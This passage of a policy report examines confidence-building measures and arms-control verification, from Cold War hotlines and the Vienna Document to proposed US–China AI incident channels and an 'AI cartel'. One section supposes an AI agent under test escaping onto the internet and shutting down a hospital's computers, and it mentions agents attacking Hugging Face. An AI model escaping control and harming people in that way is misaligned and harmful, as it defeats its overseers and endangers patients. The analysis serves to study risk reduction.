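The study supports the idea that observation discourages surprise attack, though it does not test any treaty. The effect of such satellites is hard to isolate because only a few states had them for much of the period, and the earliest owners were large powers that also had nuclear weapons.

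### Do the measures cause the peace?

Governments may adopt CBMs because relations are already improving, in which case the measures would accompany peace without causing it. In a hypothetical group of 200 pairs of states, 100 pairs have improving relations and a 2 per cent risk of war each, while the other 100 are hostile and have a 10 per cent risk each. Eighty of the friendlier pairs adopt CBMs, but only 20 of the hostile ones do. Even if the measures have no effect, the average risk is 3.6 per cent among pairs that adopted them and 8.4 per cent among the rest. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that CBMs cut the risk of war by more than half.

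The European record does not clearly show that confidence-building measures kept the peace, because states agreed to them when relations were already improving. The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Helsinki Final Act came during the détente of the 1970s. The Stockholm conference made serious progress only after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, and its rules, which included inspections, took effect less than three years before the Berlin Wall fell. Gorbachev's change of policy could explain both the inspections and the peace.

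Ceasefires provide a better test, because many states sign them while they are still bitter enemies. In *Peace Time*, Fortna examined whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts. She used hazard analysis, which estimates how the risk of renewed fighting changes over time, and controlled for factors such as the cost of the war, the balance of forces and whether one side had won decisively. Peace lasted longer after agreements that included demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or joint commissions for settling disputes.

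Fortna also found that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace will be difficult to keep. Selection in her cases should therefore make strong agreements look less effective than they are, yet peace still lasted longer after them. This makes her evidence much more persuasive than the peaceful decades in Europe. However, several of the terms she studied go beyond sharing information. A demilitarised zone, for example, separates two armies, so its success is little evidence that exchanging troop numbers works. A joint commission is closer to the annual naval meetings that survived the crisis of 1980.

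### Russia before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia weakened the notification rules long before 2022. Lehti (2023), in *Use and abuse of international law*, cites an estimate that the Zapad exercise of 2013 involved up to three times as many troops as Russia had notified. ECFR's *Rehearsals for war* describes how Russia also ran separate exercises at the same time, each small enough to avoid foreign observers. In 2018 Russia advertised an exercise with about 300,000 troops farther east, where the Vienna Document does not apply. Lehti calls this a double standard because Russia was open about troop numbers only where it had no duty to report them.

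Some of the evasion was legal, because since 1986 governments have not had to announce an exercise until it starts if the troops themselves get no warning. Under the Stockholm Document, they needed to invite observers to such exercises only if they lasted more than 72 hours. The exemption allows armies to test their readiness, but it also lets a state assemble a large force without notice. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, found that NATO saw Russia's use of these exercises in the far north as a breach of the spirit of the rules, while Norway regarded them as routine and did not complain. Norway's reaction shows how regular evasion can make unannounced exercises seem normal.

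In April 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the Ukrainian government used the Vienna Document to call a meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversees the rules. Russia reportedly stayed away but accepted a Swiss inspection in May. Davis, in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, sets out what happened the following winter:

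- In January 2022 Russia refused a Latvian inspection, reportedly citing Covid-19.
- On 9 February the Baltic states asked Belarus to explain its coming exercise with Russia. Belarus replied that the exercise was too small to report.
- On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain its troop movements. Russia missed the 48-hour deadline for a reply.
- On 14 February Belarus and Ukraine agreed to observe each other's exercises.
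- Russia did not attend OSCE meetings on 15 and 18 February.
- On 24 February Russian forces attacked Ukraine, some of them from Belarus.

The United States said at the last of these meetings that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, including security units and Russian-led forces in the east. This buildup was visible without inspections. Better rules could have closed the loopholes Russia had used since 2013, although Russia refused to update the document unless NATO changed its behaviour. But by February 2022 Russia meant to attack, and a lower threshold would not have stopped it.

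Davis credits the Vienna Document with drawing attention to the build-up, which is a limited success. Russia's silence was also a warning, since a government with an innocent explanation would have gained by giving it. Lehti is more critical of the other governments, which held back their main economic sanctions until the invasion had begun. The warning had little value because they waited to see whether it was true.

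### Deception about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them when negotiating the final text. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, just before the signing. The programme became the largest of its kind that any country has run, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

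The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification mechanism. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information each year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease as a confidence-building measure. The Soviet Union took part while hiding its biological weapons programme. In May 1990 the American and British governments confronted Moscow with what they knew about the programme, and the organisations that ran it drafted the Soviet denial. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who delivered the denial, later wrote that the deputy foreign minister said he knew none of it was true.

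Soviet leaders intended to cheat from the start, but the treaty was also badly designed because it gave other states no way to catch them. A state's declaration that it is complying is worth very little unless others can inspect its laboratories. Inspections might not have exposed everything, since a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, but they would have made the deception riskier and more expensive.

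They might also have removed one of the motives for it. Alibek and many of his colleagues believed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme after renouncing it in 1969. He says he changed his mind in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that visited American sites and found only abandoned or peaceful facilities. By then, Soviet weapons work had continued for another two decades.

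### Calls that nobody answered

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a special crisis line, but Wei declined to speak to him (Fortune, *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon*, 2023). The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for a conversation (The Washington Times, 2023). In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, American officials also spent hours trying to get Chinese officers to take their calls.

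Nothing suggests that China was preparing an attack in either case. In 2023 it withheld communication as a protest. North Korea has done the same to South Korea, and left one set of lines unanswered for almost two years until January 2018. A government that sees answering a call as a favour to the other side will stop answering when it is angry, which is when a crisis line is most useful.

China's reluctance is also partly strategic. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* describes Beijing as suspicious of how Washington uses hotlines. If American pilots and captains can count on a phone call to smooth over an accident, they may take more risks near the Chinese coast. Leaving the Americans uncertain is dangerous, but it is not irrational, because on this view it gives China some safety.

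Better design could help with the first problem, though no routine can make a government answer if it thinks silence serves it better. Wei held a senior title but did not command China's forces, so even a successful call might not have reached the officers who mattered. American and Soviet operators tested their line every day, so using it became a habit. The two navies' annual meetings survived 1980 because American officials decided that being angry was a reason to keep talking. By contrast, China cancelled regular talks on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024.

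### When a state expects to gain by attacking

Observation can stop an attack that depends on surprise. Suppose that a surprise attack has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that the war would do 50 worth of damage to the attacker, win or lose. The attack is then worth 10. If observers remove the surprise and the chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, the attacker can expect to lose 10, so it does better not to attack. But if the prize is worth 200 to the attacker, an attack without surprise is still worth 30, and observation does not prevent it.

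Russia's invasion resembled the second case, at least as Russian leaders saw it. Shortly before it began, Gartzke and Early acknowledged that exposure is not always enough to prevent aggression. After the invasion, they noted that satellite images were helping Ukrainian forces anticipate Russian moves. Observation had failed to prevent the war but made the attack less effective.

Russian leaders wrongly expected to take Kyiv within days because they misjudged Ukraine's will to fight and the quality of their own army. Ukraine had reported its forces under the Vienna Document for years, but no one could tell from those figures how hard its soldiers would resist. CBMs correct some false beliefs much better than others. They can show that a military exercise is not preparation for an attack, but they cannot easily change the mind of a leader who holds a neighbouring country in contempt.

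Schaller (2020), in *No Fair-Weather Instrument*, argues that much of the trust created by the European confidence-building measures is among people who do not decide on war. An inspector may come to trust the officers he meets over years of visits to foreign barracks, but he will not take part when his president considers an invasion. Schaller recommends more contact at higher political and military levels.

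Confidence-building measures do not solve the commitment problem, because accurate information about what a rival is doing today cannot guarantee what it will do once it is stronger. A well-informed president may therefore still want to attack. If a state has correctly judged that it would gain by fighting now, a hotline or notification of the rival's military exercises will not remove that incentive.

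## Confidence-building measures for AI: proposals and agreements

AI gives governments new ways to misjudge one another. A drone may turn towards a warship because its software misread a radar echo, and the captain has to guess whether anyone ordered the turn. A hospital's computers may fail because a foreign company lost control of an AI experiment, and the victims may think they are under attack.

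### Rules for machines without crews

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adapts Cold War confidence-building measures to military AI. They start from the observation that a human crew can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even in situations its designers never imagined. A government that sends such a system into disputed waters has therefore decided in advance how to act in a crisis, and may not know what those actions will be.

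Uncrewed vehicles have already caused incidents between states. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a crew helped prevent escalation in this case, but Horowitz and Scharre worry that leaders may take more risks when no lives are at stake.

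Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It might set how close autonomous vehicles may come to another country's ships and how they should respond to a warning, with regular meetings to discuss violations. An autonomous vehicle would keep its distance more reliably than an aggressive captain, but every vehicle running the same software would repeat any programming mistake.

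Another proposed measure is to mark autonomous systems, which states could do with lights, paint or radio signals. A captain who knew that no person was steering an approaching boat would have more reason to suspect a fault. But an attacker could put the same mark on a boat under human control. An accurate mark would also show a rival which vehicles might be easiest to trick or steal.

Test standards address a different fear, that a rival is about to field a weapon it has barely tested. A government that believes this may skip its own tests to keep up. Shared standards would give each side some reason to think the other was still being careful. However, a foreign observer who can read a standard may not be able to see whether an army follows it.

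For nuclear weapons, Horowitz and Scharre recommend keeping people in control of launch decisions and keeping the weapons off uncrewed vehicles. Machine learning needs many examples, but a warning system has no real nuclear attacks on a modern power to learn from. Even a very accurate system would be dangerous without human control. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a system that detects every attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in a thousand would still have about 999 false alarms in every 1,000. The ban on uncrewed vehicles would be harder to agree on, because Russia would have to give up its nuclear-powered torpedo.

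### Measures for AI companies

Companies hold much of the information that could reassure a rival state. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants considered general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and their proposals need help from developers as well as governments.

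| Measure | Mistake it could correct | Progress since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Taking an accident for a deliberate attack | The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| Incident sharing | Thinking that a fault affects only one developer's systems | Leading American developers agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws and threats |
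| Model and system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and known faults | Overrating or underrating a new model | Most leading developers publish them |
| Content provenance, such as watermarks and signed recordings | Believing a forged video of a leader | China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and many Western companies add them voluntarily |
| Joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and crisis exercises | Misjudging what a system might do, or how another side would react | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and government institutes from the United States and friendly countries have run joint tests |
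| Shared datasets and tests | Treating results from different tests as comparable | Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software to the public in 2024 |

Most of this cooperation is between American companies or between friendly governments, which are the least likely to go to war with each other. China does not belong to the network of government institutes that runs the joint tests. The proposals have therefore had little chance to prevent a misunderstanding between the two leading powers.

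Content provenance could help officials identify forged recordings in wartime. In March 2022, a forged video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he quickly denied it, but a better forgery might show a president ordering a missile launch. If governments digitally signed their genuine recordings, officials could be suspicious of any that lacked a signature. This would help more than requiring labels on AI-generated videos, because forgers will not label their own work.

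System cards reassure rivals less reliably. A card that accurately describes a model's skill at breaking into computers informs a rival but may also make it more afraid. A published card also does not cover a more capable model that the company is using only internally.

Shoker and colleagues see several advantages in confidence-building measures over a treaty. Fewer parties have to negotiate, and governments that would not stake their reputation on a binding promise may still take part. The parties can change a measure as the technology changes. United Nations talks on particular weapons, by contrast, leave out general-purpose models because these are not obviously weapons.

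They also argue that rivals can cooperate on safety without revealing how to improve performance, since research on the two is largely separate. Tests for dangerous knowledge are an exception, much like the more complicated nuclear locks that Ding studied. A good set of questions about making a pathogen is itself hazardous, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass the test.

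### Declarations on military AI

Governments have found it easier to agree on principles. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, and both the United States and China endorsed the summit's general call to action. The United States also presented its own political declaration there, and reissued it that November with dozens of other countries. Its supporters promise to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises resemble the test standards that Horowitz and Scharre wanted, but nobody checks whether countries keep their promises.

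| Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Led | Did not join |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

About 60 countries supported the Seoul document, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration there. The hosts in The Hague and Seoul did not invite Russia because of its war in Ukraine. A country that refuses to sign may still use AI carefully, and the Pentagon's own rules require senior review of many autonomous weapons. But none of these documents is legally binding, so signing would have imposed few constraints. If Washington and Beijing will not accept even those constraints alongside other countries, a demanding multilateral agreement is unlikely soon.

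The United Nations General Assembly has passed several nonbinding resolutions on military uses of AI, which call for reports and discussion. In December 2023 it adopted its first on lethal autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it adopted one on military AI more broadly. Russia voted against both. In late 2025 it passed one on the dangers of AI in nuclear command and control, which the United States and Russia opposed.

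Washington and Beijing have cooperated more readily on civilian AI. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. Both resolutions excluded military uses, so this cooperation is weak evidence of how the two would behave in a crisis.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The commitment matters because each government had reason to wonder whether the other might automate retaliation so that its weapons would still fire if its leaders died.

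The Lima commitment is narrower than an earlier American proposal. The first version of the American political declaration, in February 2023, called on states to keep people involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The United States dropped that clause before reissuing the declaration in November. A government could keep the Lima promise while letting AI decide whether a radar signal is a missile, the stage at which Stanislav Petrov prevented a mistake in 1983. A president with ten minutes to act, given only the AI's conclusion, would have limited control over the decision.

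On 20 November 2026, two years after Lima, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a broader agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more general. It spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. The American government has also not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might approve a whole operation or have to confirm every strike. Even confirming every strike may provide little human control, since an officer who approves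 120 strikes in an hour has 30 seconds for each.

The 2026 understanding therefore covers more than the 2024 statement but is weaker evidence of what China has promised. Russia took no part in the Lima statement. However, Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, when all three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, and could use those talks to extend the Lima promise to Russia.

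### The dialogue and the incident channel

Chinese and American diplomats held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not lead to regular talks. The present effort began in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent suggested a way for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, and that chip export controls were not up for discussion. The Chinese commerce ministry described the conversation between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

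Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprinted the sentences each government published.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
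| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts match closely enough to suggest that officials agreed on the wording. The clearest difference is the name. Berkowitz reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, but the Chinese government published its version with the ordinary term. The difference doesn't affect the channel, but it shows that two governments can describe the same agreement differently within a day, which would be a serious problem if they were describing what counts as an attack.

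Neither text defines "incident." Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction affects which government has to notify the other. After an accident, the country whose company lost control can warn the other. No government will use the channel to announce its own attack, but if criminals use an American model to attack both countries, either government may have the information first.

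It is also unclear who would answer an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had publicly named the people who would staff the channel or explained what they would do after an alert. Neither September text gave AI companies any duties. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

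In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of a direct channel for serious incidents, though VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working yet.

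Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, with Bessent and He present. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks. The Chinese side also announced a future action plan for the whole relationship. On his return, Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

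Officials had scheduled the formal dialogue, which was separate, for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unconfirmed whether they met that day, and no result is public. The November diplomacy is therefore known to have produced only statements by the two leaders and Bessent, with no published definition of an incident, list of contacts or testing procedure.

### When an agent shuts down a hospital

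Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and it escapes onto the internet and disables the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. Surgeons cancel operations and ambulances go to other hospitals. The staff notice at once, but they can tell only that someone has broken into the computers.

The American company has to notice that its agent is responsible and report this to an official who can act. The US government must then decide that the incident deserves a warning, and someone has to reach a Chinese official with the authority to tell the hospital, the police and the armed forces. The table compares an unprepared system with a prepared one. The nine-day figure comes from OpenAI's slow discovery of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the 24-hour report comes from California's rule for incidents that put lives in imminent danger. The other times are invented.

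| Step | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices | 9 days | 12 hours |
| The company reports | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| California passes the report to Washington | 24 hours | Unnecessary, because the company reports directly |
| Washington decides to warn Beijing | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| The right Chinese official receives the warning | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 12.5 days | 21 hours |

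If Chinese investigators trace the break-in to American computers within two days, only the prepared system warns them before they reach their own conclusion. In the unprepared system, an instant hotline would shorten the delay from 12.5 days to 12. The September agreement mostly concerns the last step, but most of the delay occurs earlier, within one country.

Every step can also fail outright. The company's lawyers may fear that a report will be used against it in court. American officials may withhold details because they would help Chinese spies, or because they suspect that the agent was part of an intelligence operation nobody has told them about. The Chinese official may be a trade negotiator with no authority over hospitals, or may decline the call because the two governments are quarrelling about something else.

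If the warning does arrive, Beijing has to believe it. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not deliberate. A claim of innocence alone would not be very convincing, since an attacker would make the same claim. It would be more convincing to send the addresses the agent was using, a record of its instructions and a way to shut it out. An attacker would be reluctant to send these because they would end the attack.

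Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It believes Washington would send a detailed warning in time after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. A warning would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident to 89 per cent, and silence would lower it to 18 per cent.

Washington's silence is dangerous if Beijing overestimates how well American companies detect accidents. Suppose the companies detect so few that Washington could warn Beijing in time about only 20 per cent of them. Silence would then leave the chance of an accident at 47 per cent, so Beijing should learn almost nothing from it. But if enthusiastic announcements about the new channel had led Beijing to assume the higher warning rate, it might conclude that it was probably under attack. Governments that advertise a channel before their companies can supply it with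 warnings could make an honest failure to warn look like evidence of an attack.

If a Chinese company's agent instead disabled an American hospital, the company might have to admit a serious failure to a government that can punish it severely, and officials might prefer to hide the embarrassment. When the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union similarly said nothing to other countries until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

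Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It applies when radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, and it lists what the warning must contain, including the time, place and nature of the accident. Washington and Beijing could define an AI incident in the same way, by its likely effect on the other country. They could require an immediate call when an AI agent threatens lives or vital services abroad, and leave lesser break-ins for a routine monthly report so that the people who answer the calls aren't swamped. Unreported AI incidents could be harder to trace than nuclear accidents, however, because foreign instruments can measure radiation that crosses a border, while an agent can delete the logs that would show where it came from.

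### Whether a thin channel can grow

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow, VOA reported. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reason to guard their secrets. McGuire still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and could build some confidence.

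Trump has given mixed signals about guardrails on AI. In September he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which he has made clear he does not want to share with China. Two months later he promised guardrails together with Xi, but during the same trip he repeated his opposition to rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. His worry about sharing the lead hardly applies to incident warnings, because China would learn almost nothing about how to build an agent from a message that one had escaped. It applies more to an exchange of testing methods, which could show Chinese developers what American companies look for and how advanced their models are.

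Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If so, the American government would lose interest in talks as China caught up, just when misunderstandings became more dangerous.

Supporters reply that channels between states often start with little substance. Shoker and colleagues see an advantage in confidence-building measures because they can start small when trust is low and grow into formal rules. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that the most realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Europe's notification rules of 1975 were modest, but compulsory inspections were added eleven years later. The Geneva meeting of 2024 also started small, but it led to nothing further. The European rules became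 stronger after a change in Soviet policy, which talks alone could not guarantee.

The new dialogue has already survived some friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

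The incident channel's link to trade could still disrupt it. Bessent and He lead the AI talks within the same process that handles tariffs, and the trade truce between their countries has a deadline in January 2027. Senior trade negotiators can get a president's attention, but if they stop meeting, the AI talks may stop too. The two governments could protect the channel by giving it to technical staff who stay in contact whatever happens to the tariffs. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful even in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. An hourly test message, like those American and Soviet hotline operators sent, would cost almost nothing, and a missed one would reveal a fault before anyone needed the channel.

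## Arms control and verification: what states can check without exposing themselves

A warning about a runaway agent can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either government builds. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies can share an interest in limiting their arms. Each superpower wanted to outdo the other, but both also wanted to avoid a war that neither intended, to suffer less if war came, and to spend less on preparing for it.

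Even when both sides would gain from cooperating, each wants the best possible deal for itself, a tension that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Schelling. Two states that would each save $50 billion may still fail to agree if each insists on terms that preserve its own lead. Governments also sign for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by the historian John Maurer, argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage.

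Trachtenberg (2025) objects in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia do not want stability, because it would preserve an order they hope to overturn. But a state that wants to overturn that order may still prefer to avoid a nuclear war or a ruinous arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that neither side would need to trust the other's aims if each could detect cheating immediately and respond.

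### Why states rarely limit their arms

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of everything it produced. A state can prove that it is not building a weapon by letting its rival send inspectors, so fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this spending. According to Coe and Vaynman, states resist inspections because inspectors also see other things. An inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it helps the inspecting state win a war.

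In their model, state B promises not to arm and state A rewards it with better terms. If B gives the future almost the same weight as the present, it keeps its promise when

*(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k*

where *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *S* is the value the deal creates, *G* is what B would gain from the new weapons compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of arming. The table uses made-up numbers, with *S* at 20 and *k* at 2.

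| Chance that secret arming succeeds | Gain from the weapons | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 33% |
| 20% | 100 | 88% |
| 10% | 200 | 89% |

Suppose that inspections good enough to give A more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would also let it learn how to cripple B's forces. In the first row, the two sides can agree on inspections that give A a chance between 33 and 50 per cent. In the other rows, no level of inspection is both strict enough for A and safe enough for B. Advanced AI could resemble those rows if a state could build it quickly or gain a great deal from having it.

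Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although Saddam Hussein meant to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that concealed the programmes and also protected his life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

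Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could easily see battleships because each took years to build in an open dockyard, but checking an air force would have meant inspecting factories that also made civilian aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if France saw the shortage, it would doubt Britain's promise of protection against Germany.

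The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory. American experts devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

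The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't establish how much of that arming the inspection problem caused. Other things also changed, especially Soviet policy under Gorbachev. The best evidence is what officials wrote at the time. In a 1951 report, for instance, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets.

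### The dead zone

Some technologies are harder than others to inspect without exposing the state being inspected. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
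| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that keep inspectors at a distance |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outside inspectors need to go inside to check how it is being used. But they learn little there about the country's tanks, ships or aircraft. When West Germany considered such inspections in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concerns about a wider military danger.

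For technologies in the dead zone, verifying an agreement requires inspections close enough to reveal military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. They also feared that inspections would reveal secrets about satellites on which their conventional forces depended. The only agreement on a dead-zone technology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was able to violate in secret because nobody could inspect its laboratories.

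Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and a government that let a rival examine it might expose many other weapons and products. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, they therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

This is a forecast rather than a finding, because their 24 cases exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, which is largely how their later chapter describes AI. The forecast is also more convincing for software than for the computers that train it, which are large and give off a lot of heat. Not every rule would require inspectors to separate military from civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, both civilian and military. Cheating would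 have been much easier to spot, but the cost to their economies might have been far too high. A ban on all large AI training runs would involve the same tradeoff.

### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Governments can also make a technology easier to check, sometimes by accident. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. The two countries agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better spy satellites, but both changes probably helped.

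Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members of their proposed "AI cartel" would put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct chips or isolated networks, and make its decisions easier to explain than those of civilian systems. Auditors would check for these features. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from its members.

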